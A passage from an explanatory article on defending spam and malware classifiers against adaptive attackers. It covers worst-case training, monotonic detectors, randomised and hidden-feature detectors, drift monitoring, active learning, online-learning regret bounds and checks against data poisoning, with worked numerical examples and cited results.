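- **Separate results for altered and withheld attacks.** Zaro recommends reporting these separately, and the gap of up to 72 points shows why. The results for each withheld type should appear individually, together with the most similar types in the training data.
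- **The dates of the training and test data.** The tester should also disclose whether anyone used the withheld attacks to adjust the detector.
- **The effort behind the attacks.** Useful measures include computing time, the number of items submitted to the detector, and hours of human work. Without them, a reader can't distinguish a strong detector from a test that ended early.
- **Known omissions.** If a spam test covers only changes to words, the report should state that it didn't test images, attachments or links.

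For the detector with a threshold of 5, a short version might read: "It catches 50% of malicious items if attackers don't respond, 20% if they can lower their scores by three points, and none if they can lower them by five. We assumed that attackers know the threshold. We didn't estimate how many can lower their scores by three points, and we didn't test attacks that avoid being scored."

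## How can a detector be built to work without a forecast?

A defender can use simulated attacks to build a detector as well as to test one. He can train it against the most damaging changes he thinks attackers could make. He can also base it on features that attackers can't easily change, or make it harder for them to find out how it classifies data.

### Training against the worst allowed change

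In worst-case training, an imaginary attacker first alters each old item in the way that hurts the detector most. With N(x) again standing for the versions of item x that she could produce, the defender looks for the weights w that give

min over w of Σᵢ max over x′ in N(xᵢ) of ℓ(f_w(x′), yᵢ)

The maximum is the same worst-case loss as in testing, and the minimum means choosing the weights that make its total as low as possible. For legitimate items, N(x) can contain just x, since their senders rarely disguise anything. The defender has to specify N(x) but doesn't need to know how likely each change is.

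Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained classifiers to withstand the deletion of any K features from an item. For a filter that adds up points, the worst deletion is easy to find, because it removes the K features that contribute most to the right answer. Suppose a filter flags messages with at least 5 points. If "cheap" is worth 6 points and "pills" and "order" are worth 1 each, a message with all three words scores 8, but only 2 once the spammer drops "cheap". If each word is worth 3 points, the message scores 9, and it still scores 6 without any one of them. Training with K = 1 therefore favours weights spread over several words, although a spammer who drops two of the three words still gets through with a score of 3.

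*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) reports that the method withstood random deletions and, to a reasonable extent, deletions of the most important features.

For more complicated detectors, finding the worst version of an item can be very hard. Developers then use adversarial training, in which they run an attack program against the detector, add the altered items to the training data with their true labels, and train again. This only approximates training on the worst versions, because the attack program may miss them.

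In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) tried adversarial training on Windows malware detectors, using 1,033 altered programs. They then ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught. Before this training, a detector made of decision trees withstood all eight attacks on 75% of the samples. Adversarially trained detectors stopped about 95% of attacks, and the training didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered programs. The improvement is large, but the attacks all came from a single software package, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

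*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that retraining on altered malware drastically increased the false-positive rate in earlier work. It proposes allowing only small changes to a PDF file's structure during training, which keeps false positives low but covers fewer attacks.

### The price of a robust threshold

In the threshold example, the defender didn't know whether the attackers' gain-to-cost ratio was 1, 3 or 5. Suppose he wants to catch at least 20% of malicious items in every case. A threshold t catches (10 − t − r)/10 of them when the ratio is r, so the hardest case is r = 5, and he needs

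(10 − t − 5)/10 ≥ 0.2

This means lowering the threshold from 5 to 3. If legitimate scores are spread evenly from 0 to 6 this time, the results are:

| Threshold | Caught if ratio is 1 | Caught if ratio is 3 | Caught if ratio is 5 | Legitimate items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 17% |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

The lower threshold meets the target in every case, but it blocks half of all legitimate mail, which few users would accept. If the ratio turns out to be 3, a threshold of 5 would have met the target, and the defender has blocked another third of legitimate mail unnecessarily.

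The amount of legitimate mail he blocks depends on the largest ratio he prepares for. For a ratio of 7 he needs a threshold of 1, which blocks 83% of legitimate mail, and for a ratio of 8 he has to block everything. So he still has to judge which future attacks to prepare for. This is easier than making a full forecast, because he doesn't have to say how likely each case is, but the result can depend heavily on the most extreme case he includes.

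A defender who allows for too many changes trains against attacks that nobody would carry out, like the meaningless strings that Benfield and colleagues' unrestricted spammer preferred, but if he allows for too few, real attackers can go further. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested two Android malware detectors designed to withstand limited changes. SEC-SVM spreads its weights over many features, like the filter that gives three points to each word, and LSE-Forest guards against changes up to a certain size. Simulated attackers who knew the detectors and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each app evaded both completely.

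A limit on the size of an attacker's changes makes sense for pictures, because people notice large changes. Gimenez and colleagues point out that nobody looks at a program's raw code, so a malware writer can add any amount of material as long as the program still works. For malware, it is therefore more useful to ask which kinds of change are possible than how large they are.

### Detectors that can't be fooled by additions

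Some changes to malware are easy in only one direction. An attacker can make a program import a library function that it never uses, but she can't easily remove one that it needs. Let each feature be 1 if a program has some property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that attackers can only turn zeros into ones. The defender then wants a detector f for which

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A detector f is monotonic if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′, which means that every feature is at least as high in x′ as in x. Adding features can raise the detector's score but never lower it, so malware it detects will still be detected however many features the attacker adds.

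In a spam filter that adds up points, this means no word can have a negative score. Suppose "cheap" adds 3 points, "meeting" subtracts 2, and the filter flags messages with at least 2 points. A spammer can get a message containing "cheap" past the filter by adding "meeting". In a monotonic filter, adding words can't lower a message's score, but the filter also blocks a colleague's message about a cheap hotel for a meeting.

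Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a detector for Windows malware. They examined 13 categories of features to find which ones attackers could easily change, and in which direction. They kept eight categories, including imported functions and file operations, and dropped others, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, because attackers could change those in either direction. They also merged some features. A program can load a library function when it starts or while it is running, and attackers can easily switch between the two, so the detector records only whether the program uses the function.

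Incer and colleagues trained and tested the detector on over a million programs. In a time-ordered test, it caught 62% of malware while flagging 1% of legitimate programs. This was about 13% worse than an ordinary detector with unrestricted features, a loss they call the "cost of security".

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to logs of what a program does while it runs. Each new line in the log can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so malware can't lower that estimate by doing harmless things afterwards.

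### How much accuracy does the guarantee cost?

Herzog and colleagues measured the loss in detection performance on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives F1 scores without any attack, in per cent.

| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotonic version | Loss |
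|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets, the new design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

No attacker got past a monotonic detector by adding code to malware. This follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the programs worked as intended. The strongest attack evaded the ordinary versions of the detectors in the table at least 96% of the time.

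The neural network in the table loses so much because all its weights have to be non-negative. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer, attackers still got everything past the detector, because added features could cancel signs of malware in the earlier layers.

MalSets avoids this problem by turning each feature of an app into 200 numbers, then keeping only the highest value in each of the 200 positions across all features. If one suspicious feature gives a 9 in some position, a thousand harmless features can't lower it. Only the last step, which combines the 200 numbers into a score, has to be monotonic, and the earlier steps can be as flexible as those of an ordinary neural network.

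MalSets also handles features that weren't in the training data. Of the distinct strings in apps from the test period, 85% hadn't appeared in 2021. The older detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 strings and ignore the rest. MalSets uses a language model to turn any string into numbers, so a new web address or component name can still count as evidence. In the monotonic version, this raised the F1 score from 35.0 to 38.4.

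Using more strings also reduces a drawback of monotonicity. If a legitimate app has every feature of some malware and a few more, a monotonic detector must give the app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used the list of 10,000 strings, but only 3% when it could use every string.

The guarantee matters less if the defender can retrain on attacked apps. When Herzog and colleagues added attacked malware to the monthly updates, the ordinary version of MalSets scored 36.7, close to the monotonic version's 38.4. The gap widened to eight points when attackers kept changing each app until it was also unlikely to be included in the updates.

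A defender can run monotonic detectors alongside ordinary ones, as Microsoft began doing in its antivirus service in late 2018. The company found that the monotonic detectors caught less malware overall but caught some that the ordinary ones missed because attackers had added harmless features. It reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotonic detector blocked malware that no other model would have blocked. The figure comes from the vendor, which doesn't give the number of false alarms, but it shows that the method can be useful outside a laboratory.

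### Features that attackers have to keep

A monotonic detector can still fail if attackers remove suspicious features, so its reliability depends on how well the defender judges which features attackers can't remove. Herzog and colleagues leave removal out of their tests, even though it is sometimes possible.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong et al., 2019) studied this question for PDF malware. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the file's malicious function. For example, a PDF that attacks a computer by running a script has to contain the script. For detectors that examine a PDF's structure, training against simulated changes to a list of features gave little protection against attacks using working files. Including the conserved features in the simulation improved the results considerably.

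Conserved features raise the attacker's costs. In the threshold example, if the defender found features that cost three times as much to change, the gain-to-cost ratio would fall from 3 to 1, and a threshold of 5 would catch 40% of malicious items instead of 20%. But such features may be worse at separating malicious items from legitimate ones.

A defender can sometimes combine two easily changed features into one that is hard to change. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of two interchangeable Windows functions, CreateFile and CreateFileEx. An attacker can replace one with the other, so neither function's count is reliable, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. The researchers' ERDALT method finds such combinations automatically by comparing programs before and after known attacks.

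They also prove that any detector that withstands all the changes in a threat model is equivalent to a monotonic detector with suitable features. Monotonic detectors are therefore more general than they seem, but the proof constructs those features from the scores of a detector that is already robust, so it doesn't show a defender how to find them without one.

The choice of features mattered more than monotonicity in their tests. They hand-picked 40 features, such as the number of imported functions, that an attacker would find hard to change without the malware's source code. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. The middle column shows how well each detector ranks malware above legitimate programs, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

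| Detector and features | Ranking score | Samples that withstood all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest, 40 chosen features | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Random forest, EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Monotonic trees, EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotonic trees, 40 chosen features | 76.2% | 100% |

With the full EMBER set, the monotonic detector was easier to evade than the ordinary random forest, because attackers could lower many of the features. With the 40 chosen features, it withstood every attack. The random forest was nearly as hard to evade and ranked programs far more accurately, so it looks like the better choice for a defender who expects attacks like these eight. But only the monotonic detector is guaranteed to withstand attacks nobody has tried, as long as they can't lower any of the 40 features.

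That condition can cease to hold. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures as a feature because malware writers struggle to get a trusted authority to sign their programs. Microsoft describes how attackers have impersonated legitimate companies to get valid certificates. LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019, carried such a certificate. Microsoft's monotonic detectors ignore certificates. Similarly, an attacker with the source code can remove imports that she couldn't have removed from the finished program. A defender therefore has to keep checking which features are hard to change, though that difficulty may well change more slowly than the attacks themselves.

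### Choosing the detector at random

An attacker can also find it hard to respond if she doesn't know exactly which detector she faces. Suppose the defender in the threshold example picks a threshold of 4 or 6 at random for each item, instead of always using 5. Legitimate scores are spread from 0 to 6, so he blocks 17% of legitimate items on average either way.

An attacker with a ratio of 3 now has two ways to disguise an item. If she lowers its score to just under 4, it always gets through. If she stops just under 6, she saves two points of effort, but the item gets through only half the time, which is worth 1.5 to her on average instead of 3. Her best choice depends on the natural score:

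- From 4 to 5.5, she lowers the score to just under 4 and always gets through.
- From 5.5 to 7.5, she accepts an even chance, lowering the score to just under 6 if necessary.
- Above 7.5, disguising the item isn't worth the effort, so the defender catches it.

He catches half of the 20% in the middle group and all of the top 25%, for a total of 35%. A fixed threshold of 5 catches only 20%, with the same number of false alarms.

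This advantage disappears if the attacker can freely resend the same item. She then lowers it to just under 6 and keeps sending it until the detector happens to use the higher threshold. Only items above 9 aren't worth disguising, so the defender permanently stops just 10%, the same as with a fixed threshold of 6.

Sethi and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simulation with five datasets. Their detector gave random answers to items about which its component models disagreed, which reduced attackers' success rate by about 23% on average. But attackers who submitted each test item five times and trusted only consistent answers recovered most of the loss. Sethi and colleagues also cite a 2014 result by Vorobeychik and Li that a defender should choose among detectors with equal probability if attackers want to get particular items through, but should not randomise if any item will do.

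In *A Research Agenda* (2019), Ian Goodfellow recommended models that change every time they run, to counter attackers who find one mistake and repeat it. Suppose a fixed filter misses one spam message in a hundred. A spammer who finds such a message can send a million copies, and the filter will miss them all. A filter that changes between copies may catch many of them, unless the message looks legitimate to every version. Goodfellow presented this idea, with a simple example, as a direction for research, not a defence ready for use.

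*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) describes a Windows malware detector that also changes how it processes each item. It rounds the features more coarsely when its confidence is low, and gives more weight to a second set of features. Attacks on it succeeded 34.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% after adversarial training. It needed 1.76 times as much computation as an undefended detector, while Chaudhary and Doppalpudi estimate that adversarial training needs about ten times as much. The attacks changed lists of features and produced no working malware, so the success rates may not apply to real programs.

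### Hiding some of the features

Randomisation makes a detector's answers harder to interpret, but they still contain information about every feature it uses. Sethi and colleagues propose leaving some useful features out of the detector, so that attackers can't learn from its answers that those features matter.

Their reasoning starts from a drawback of very strict detectors. Suppose legitimate items have ten properties. A detector that requires all ten is hard to evade, but an attacker who gets past it has learned to imitate legitimate items completely. The defender then can't tell the attacker's items from legitimate ones, even after retraining. A detector that checks only five properties is easier to evade, but the attacker's items will probably lack some of the other five.

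To test this, Sethi and colleagues trained detectors on a random half of the features in each of the five datasets. The data covered phishing pages, mouse movements of people and bots, two sets of handwritten digits, and artificial data. This lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. Attackers then sent test items to each detector and used its answers to evade it about 99% of the time.

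Detectors trained on the hidden half did much better against the same attacks. Attackers evaded them 47% of the time on phishing pages, 65% on mouse movements, 67% on the artificial data, and 32% on both sets of digits. The defender could therefore use the hidden features to respond once an attack had begun, but they didn't stop it.

Hiding features also made some attacks easier to notice. Sethi and colleagues measured the share of successful attacks that caused strong disagreement among a group of models, each trained on half of all the features. On phishing pages, hiding features raised this share from 19% to 56%. On mouse movements, it rose only from 0.2% to 7.5%, so most attacks would still have gone unnoticed.

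### Does this depend too much on secrecy?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should have to be secret, because a stolen key is easier to replace than a whole system. By this standard, a detector is badly built if it stops working once attackers discover its design.

Randomisation can meet the standard. In the example with thresholds of 4 and 6, the attacker knows both thresholds and how the defender chooses between them, and only the next draw is secret. But the attacker can still defeat the detector by resending, even though that draw stays secret.

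Hidden features are harder to justify. Sethi and colleagues reply that attackers know all of the features and that the defender conceals only which ones matter, but the method depends on keeping that secret. The defender could treat the hidden set as a key, choosing it at random and changing it from time to time. Unlike a cryptographic key, the set gradually loses its value, because attackers can start probing the hidden features as soon as the defender uses them to block anything.

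An attacker who knows about the method may not need to discover the hidden set. She can imitate legitimate items in every feature she can change, whether or not it seems to affect the detector's answers. The simulated attackers didn't try this because they relied on what they had learned by probing. Nasr and colleagues' tests of language-model defences showed that a defence can do far worse once attackers design their attacks around it.

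An attacker can't imitate everything about legitimate data. A phishing page that steals passwords has to ask for a password, whatever else it copies from a real log-in page. Hidden features should therefore be most reliable when they are also hard to change, but the defender could use such features without hiding them.

A defender can also make testing riskier for attackers without keeping the design secret. Microsoft moved many of its detectors to its own servers, so malware writers can't test against them in private. They must either release malware untested or test it where Microsoft can observe them. This protection is weaker if attackers can build a close copy of the detector and test against that.

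## How can a detector recover after the attacks change?

Attackers who build a close copy of a detector, or who keep trying, will probably get something past it eventually. The harm then depends on how quickly the defender responds. If a new attack gets 1,000 items through each day, a defender who recovers in three days lets through 3,000, while one who waits a month for the next update lets through 30,000.

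For a detector to recover, the defender has to notice the change, withhold verdicts that are no longer reliable, choose items for people to label, retrain, and check that nobody has tampered with the new data. None of these steps requires predicting how attacks will change, but attackers can interfere with all of them.

### Noticing a change without labels

The most direct sign of drift is a fall in accuracy, but a defender can measure accuracy only on labeled items, and labels often arrive late. Many methods for detecting drift therefore monitor the incoming data instead. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that a monitor that reacts to every change in the features raises many false alarms, because many changes don't affect the detector's accuracy. Checking each false alarm uses up labels.

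An earlier method, MD3, tracks only the share of items the detector is unsure about. If that share jumps, the data have probably changed in a way that matters to the detector. But an attacker who has studied the detector can send only items that it confidently accepts as legitimate, so the share doesn't rise.

Sethi and Kantardzic designed Predict-Detect for this kind of attacker. It ranks the features by how well they separate the two classes, then deals them out alternately to two models. The front model gives all the verdicts, so attackers can learn about it by sending test items. The hidden model never answers anyone. The defender tracks how often the two disagree:

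Dₜ = λ · Dₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · dₜ

Here dₜ is 1 if the models disagree about item t and 0 if they agree. Because λ is slightly below 1, D is a running average that gives older items progressively less weight. The system raises an alarm when D moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level.

Suppose the models normally disagree about 4% of items, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the alarm sounds when disagreement is more than three standard deviations above normal, or 7%. If a tenth of the traffic is a new attack that gets past the front model, and the hidden model flags half of it, disagreement rises to about 8.6% and the alarm sounds. If the attack makes up only 2% of the traffic, disagreement rises to about 4.9% and the alarm does not sound.

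After an alarm, the defender labels a batch of items and retrains only if accuracy really has fallen. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this with simulated attackers who probed the detector, attacked it, and started again after each repair. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five such cycles.

| Data | Never updated | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Every item labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 50.7 | 62.4 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
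| Mouse movements | 54.8 | 54.9 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 52.9 | 73.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Artificial data | 55.1 | 54.9 | 90.5 | 94.8 |

Predict-Detect came close to the ideal case while using labels for only 5% of the items. The simulation made this easier because legitimate items never changed and attackers didn't suspect that a hidden model existed. In practice, an update to legitimate software could also make the models disagree. The version in the table splits the features again after each attack, which gradually exposes the hidden features. Keeping the original split avoids this but lowers accuracy by about two points on average.

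The defender can also use disagreement among the models to decide what to label. In a test on the artificial data, attacks made up a tenth of the items, and the defender could label a tenth of each batch. When he chose at random, 10% of the labelled items were malicious, and the detector's F1 score over the whole stream was 0.72. When he chose up to half of the items to label from those on which the models disagreed, 43% of the labelled items were malicious, and the F1 score was 0.86.

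### Withholding doubtful verdicts

When a detector shows signs of failing, the defender can stop trusting some of its answers until the next update. Transcend, which Jordaney and co-authors introduced in 2017, sets aside items that look unusual for the class the detector assigned to them.

It starts with a measure of how unusual an item is. For a detector that separates the classes with a straight boundary, an item close to the boundary counts as unusual. Transcend then calculates

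p = share of known items in the assigned class that are at least as unusual as the new one

Suppose the detector flags an app as malicious, but only 20 of 1,000 known malicious apps lie at least as close to the boundary, so p is 0.02. If the defender has set a minimum p of 0.05 for malicious verdicts, he withholds the verdict and sends the app to an analyst. Verdicts that an app is legitimate have a separate minimum. He sets both minimums by checking which values best separate correct verdicts from wrong ones on apps he has already labelled.

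The original version was too slow for large collections because it retrained the detector once for every training item. In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) estimated that it would need 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their fastest replacement, which sets aside part of the training data to calculate p, took 11.5 hours.

The DREBIN detector was trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested, without retraining, on apps from the next four years. The table shows the area under time (AUT) of the F1 score over those 48 months for three ways of calculating p.

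| Method | AUT, all verdicts | AUT, verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out items in ten batches | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Set aside one part of the data | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Ten models that vote | 0.48 | 0.95 |

With the first two methods, the verdicts that weren't withheld had an F1 score above 0.8 for two years. Withholding verdicts based on the detector's own probabilities worked much less well, with an AUT of 0.53 at best. A detector can assign a high probability to a wrong verdict about something new.

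Barbero and colleagues report an F1 score of zero on the withheld apps for the first two methods, which means that the detector would have missed all the withheld malware. Their conclusion that it would have misclassified every withheld app goes slightly too far, because F1 doesn't count legitimate apps that the detector would have correctly let through. Some users may therefore have waited needlessly for harmless apps.

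On average, the system withheld verdicts on about 26 apps a day, and the number rose each year. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate by Miller and co-authors that an average company can label 80 items a day, so the load looks manageable for a collection of this size. But *FARM*, a 2026 paper on Windows malware, cites an industry figure of over 300,000 samples detected per day. Withholding even 1% of verdicts at that volume would leave over 3,000 items a day to label. Because of this volume, *FARM* combines a quick response to new samples with slower updates of the whole model.

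### Choosing what to label

Analysts can label only a small fraction of the items, so it matters which ones they label. In active learning, the detector picks the items whose labels should help it most, usually those it is least certain about.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, improved on this rule by measuring how similar each new app is to known ones. Their detector turns an app into a point in space. During training, it places the points according to three distance rules, where m is a fixed number:

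- Two malicious apps from the same family should be as close together as possible.
- Two malicious apps from different families, or two legitimate apps, should be no more than m apart.
- A malicious app and a legitimate app should be at least 2m apart.

To decide whether a new app needs a label, the detector treats its own verdict as correct and measures how badly the app's distances to its nearest neighbours break these rules. Suppose m is 1 and the detector classifies an app as legitimate. Its legitimate neighbours are 0.5 away, which the rules allow, but it also has malicious neighbours 0.5 away, which should be at least 2 away. The shortfall of 1.5 gives the app a high uncertainty score, so an analyst examines it. An altered version of familiar malware that lands among other malicious apps breaks no rule, so it doesn't need a label.

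Without updates, a detector trained on one year's apps went from an F1 score of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. From 2012 to 2018, such a detector missed 38% of malware on average. The table shows the share of malware missed when analysts label a fixed number of apps each month. It compares the new method with what was usually the best older method, a support vector machine for which analysts label the apps it classifies with the least certainty.

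| Labels per month | Older method, apps to 2018 | New method, apps to 2018 | Older method, 2020–21 | New method, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

On the older apps, the first 50 labels cut the share of malicious apps missed from 38% to about 15%, although they cover little more than 1% of a month's apps. The next 150 cut it by another six points. On the newer apps, going from 50 to 200 labels made no difference to the new method, so a defender can't assume that more labels will help. Both methods flagged under 1% of legitimate apps throughout.

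Chen and colleagues' method chose apps to label from the family responsible for the most missed malware, while the older method didn't, so theirs recovered sooner when that family appeared. They also found it better to continue training the existing model each month than to retrain from scratch, perhaps because a few hundred new labels have little influence among tens of thousands of old ones.

The experiment simulated analysts by labeling each app the method selected with the verdict that antivirus scanners later settled on. Real analysts would have to decide within the month, without those later verdicts, and would get some apps wrong. The apps that are hardest for a detector to classify may well be the hardest for people too.

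### Retraining on a few new examples

Ordinary retraining may make poor use of a small set of new labels, because old malware often contains patterns that used to help the detector but no longer do. For example, packed malware may consist mostly of instructions that reserve storage space. A detector trained on many packed samples can learn to rely on those instructions and then miss malware that has fewer of them.

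Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, try to make the detector rely on patterns that old and new malware share. They describe each program by its control flow graph, a map of which blocks of code can run after which others, and train three networks together. One turns the graph into a list of numbers, one uses those numbers to classify the program, and one tries to tell from them whether the program is old or new. The first two networks minimise

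loss on old items + λ₁ · loss on new items + λ₂ · success at telling old from new

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. If the third network can't distinguish old programs from new ones, the description contains little that is specific to either period, so what the detector learned from thousands of old examples should also apply to the new ones.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Windows malware collected in 2024. They trained on March to May, added some labelled programs from July and tested on August, then repeated the update with programs from August and tested on September. With 200 new labels, their detector was about as accurate as two existing detectors trained on 75% of the test month's malware (over 1,000 samples each time). Continuing to train an existing model in the ordinary way took 500 labels to reach the same accuracy.

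Those two detectors were only 77% and 79% accurate, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. They were trained on only one month of data, and Li and colleagues' detector also used the spring data. The saving in labels is still useful, but a detector with that accuracy makes far too many errors to run unattended.

In another test, Li and colleagues used seven malware families that had each changed markedly at some point. Models trained only on the earlier versions lost between 23% and 39% of their accuracy on the later ones. Given ten labelled examples of each class from after the change, the new method classified 83% of programs correctly.

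The detector can also set aside families it has never seen, using an extra check that marks programs far from all the known ones. Analysts can then group and name the marked programs. The check marked 97% of the unfamiliar samples as unknown when there was one new family, and 83% when there were nine. In both cases, the detector passed fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar samples as legitimate. As with the withheld families in earlier tests, these figures depend on how different the new families are from the old.

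### Learning after every item

A defender who receives labels continuously can update the detector after every item instead of every month. This is called online learning, and it has a guarantee that holds whatever attackers do.

Suppose the defender has N rules to choose from, such as 16 spam filters with different settings. Each rule starts with a weight of 1. For each message, he picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight. When he learns the true label, he multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−ηℓ). Here ℓ is the rule's loss on that message, between 0 and 1, and η sets how fast he adapts. Rules that make many errors soon have very little weight.

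His regret is his total loss minus that of the best single rule on the same messages. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) that after T rounds the expected regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term bounds the extra errors from adapting slowly, and the second bounds those from overreacting. The best η makes the two terms equal, which gives a total bound of √(T ln N / 2). For 16 rules and 10,000 messages, η is about 0.047 and each term is about 59, so the defender makes at most about 118 more errors than the best rule, or 1.2 per hundred messages. This holds however the messages arise, even if attackers know the algorithm, as long as they can't see the defender's next random choice.

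The guarantee requires a label for every message, including those the defender let through, and it weakens if labels arrive late. If each label takes 100 rounds to arrive, the defender can run 100 copies of the algorithm in turn. Each copy then handles every hundredth message and has the label for its previous message before it acts again. Each copy has a regret of at most about 12 over its 100 messages, so the bound on the total regret is nearly 1,200, ten times the earlier bound.

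The best single rule may also be bad. If attackers alternate between text and images, and each rule can handle only one of them, even the best rule fails about half the time, so matching it achieves little. The defender can instead try to match the best schedule for switching among rules, by treating every schedule as a rule in its own right. There are about nine quadrillion ways to switch among 16 rules three times in 10,000 rounds, but the bound on regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so the defender's regret compared with the best such schedule is at most about 430. This works well for a few large changes in the attacks, but the bound soon becomes useless if attackers change tactics every few messages.

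Some developers have tried to do without human labels. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, updates itself by treating its own verdicts as the true labels. In a test by Barbero and colleagues, its performance was mediocre but fairly stable for most of two years, then collapsed in the last four months. Once the detector started making more errors, it trained on them and made still more.

### When attackers react to the rule

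Like the guarantee in Farina and Perdomo's theorem, regret ignores how attackers would have reacted to a different rule.

Suppose a mail provider has two filters. Filter A rejects spam immediately with an error notice, from which spammers learn what to change. Filter B accepts everything and silently moves spam to a separate folder. On the same mail, B's error rate is always ten points higher, because users overlook some legitimate messages in the folder. Spammers base each day's mail on what they learned the day before.

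| Filter used the day before | Error rate of A today | Error rate of B today |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 20% |

A provider who always uses A has an error rate of 50%. His regret is zero, because B would have done worse on the mail he received each day. Yet if he had always used B, his error rate would have been 20%. An online learner ends up with A, since A looks better every day.

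*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed policy regret to correct this. Policy regret is the defender's loss minus the loss he would have had if he had used the other rule from the start and attackers had reacted to it. In the example, always using A has a policy regret of 30 points a day.

Keeping policy regret low is much harder. Arora and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against attackers with unlimited memory, at least when the defender sees only the loss of the rule he used. Such attackers can let the filter they meet on the first day determine how they behave from then on, so a defender who starts with the wrong filter can never make up for it.

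If attackers react only to the last few rounds, the defender can do better by keeping each rule in place for a long block of rounds. Only the first few rounds of a block still reflect the previous rule, so the average over the block shows how attackers respond to the current one. In the example, running each filter for two weeks would be enough to show that B is better. The defender has to accept some bad weeks to learn this, and he learns more slowly about everything else. Real attackers also keep tools they built long ago, so the defender has to judge how far back their memory goes.

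### Hiding drift and faking it

An attacker gains time if the defender doesn't notice the change. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tested whether altered malware could get past a detector without disturbing the statistics that a drift monitor uses. They compared the detector's scores for original and altered samples from the BODMAS collection. One of their measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, compares the share of each group that scores below a given value and takes the largest difference across all values.

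With very small alterations, this statistic was 0.018. It fell to 0.012 when the simulated attacker also tried to stay close to the original malware, and no monitor raised an alarm in either case. But the attack also achieved very little. The two shares never differed by more than 0.018, so at any detection threshold the alterations could have let through at most an additional 1.8% of the malware. Two other versions of the attack had a statistic of 0.087 and set off a monitor. Larger alterations let more malware through but also left clearer signs of drift. The simulated attackers had full access to the detector and changed only lists of features, so the test doesn't show how well anyone could hide a working program.

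In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot studied a defender who also has people inspect the 500 most unusual items in a month, roughly a tenth of the total. To succeed, malware has to pass the detector as legitimate and stay out of those 500. Against CADE, which measures how far an item lies from the centre of each known class, large alterations got the malware past the detector but made it look unusual, so the overall success rate fell as the alterations grew.

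Transcendent, Barbero and colleagues' version of Transcend, didn't always have this advantage. It measured distance from the boundary between the classes, and by that measure an item far on the legitimate side looks typical, even if it is odd in other ways. A defender could use both measures, though Yang, Lie and Papernot don't test the combination.

An attacker can also try to create drift that doesn't matter. If the defender labels the 200 strangest items each month, a flood of strange but harmless files can take up all 200 labels, leaving none for the real attack. The defender can reduce this risk by picking some of the items at random. If 50 of the 200 are random and an attack makes up 2% of all items, the defender has a 64% chance of seeing at least one example. If the attack makes up 10%, the defender is almost certain to see one. The random items also provide an unbiased estimate of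 how much the detector misses, which the strangest items can't.

### Checking the new data before using it

Retraining gives attackers a chance to poison the detector, as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes showed. Nelson and colleagues, who designed that attack, also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. For each new message, it trains a small filter with and without the message and compares the two versions on trusted mail. If the message makes the filter noticeably worse, the defender leaves that message out of the training data.

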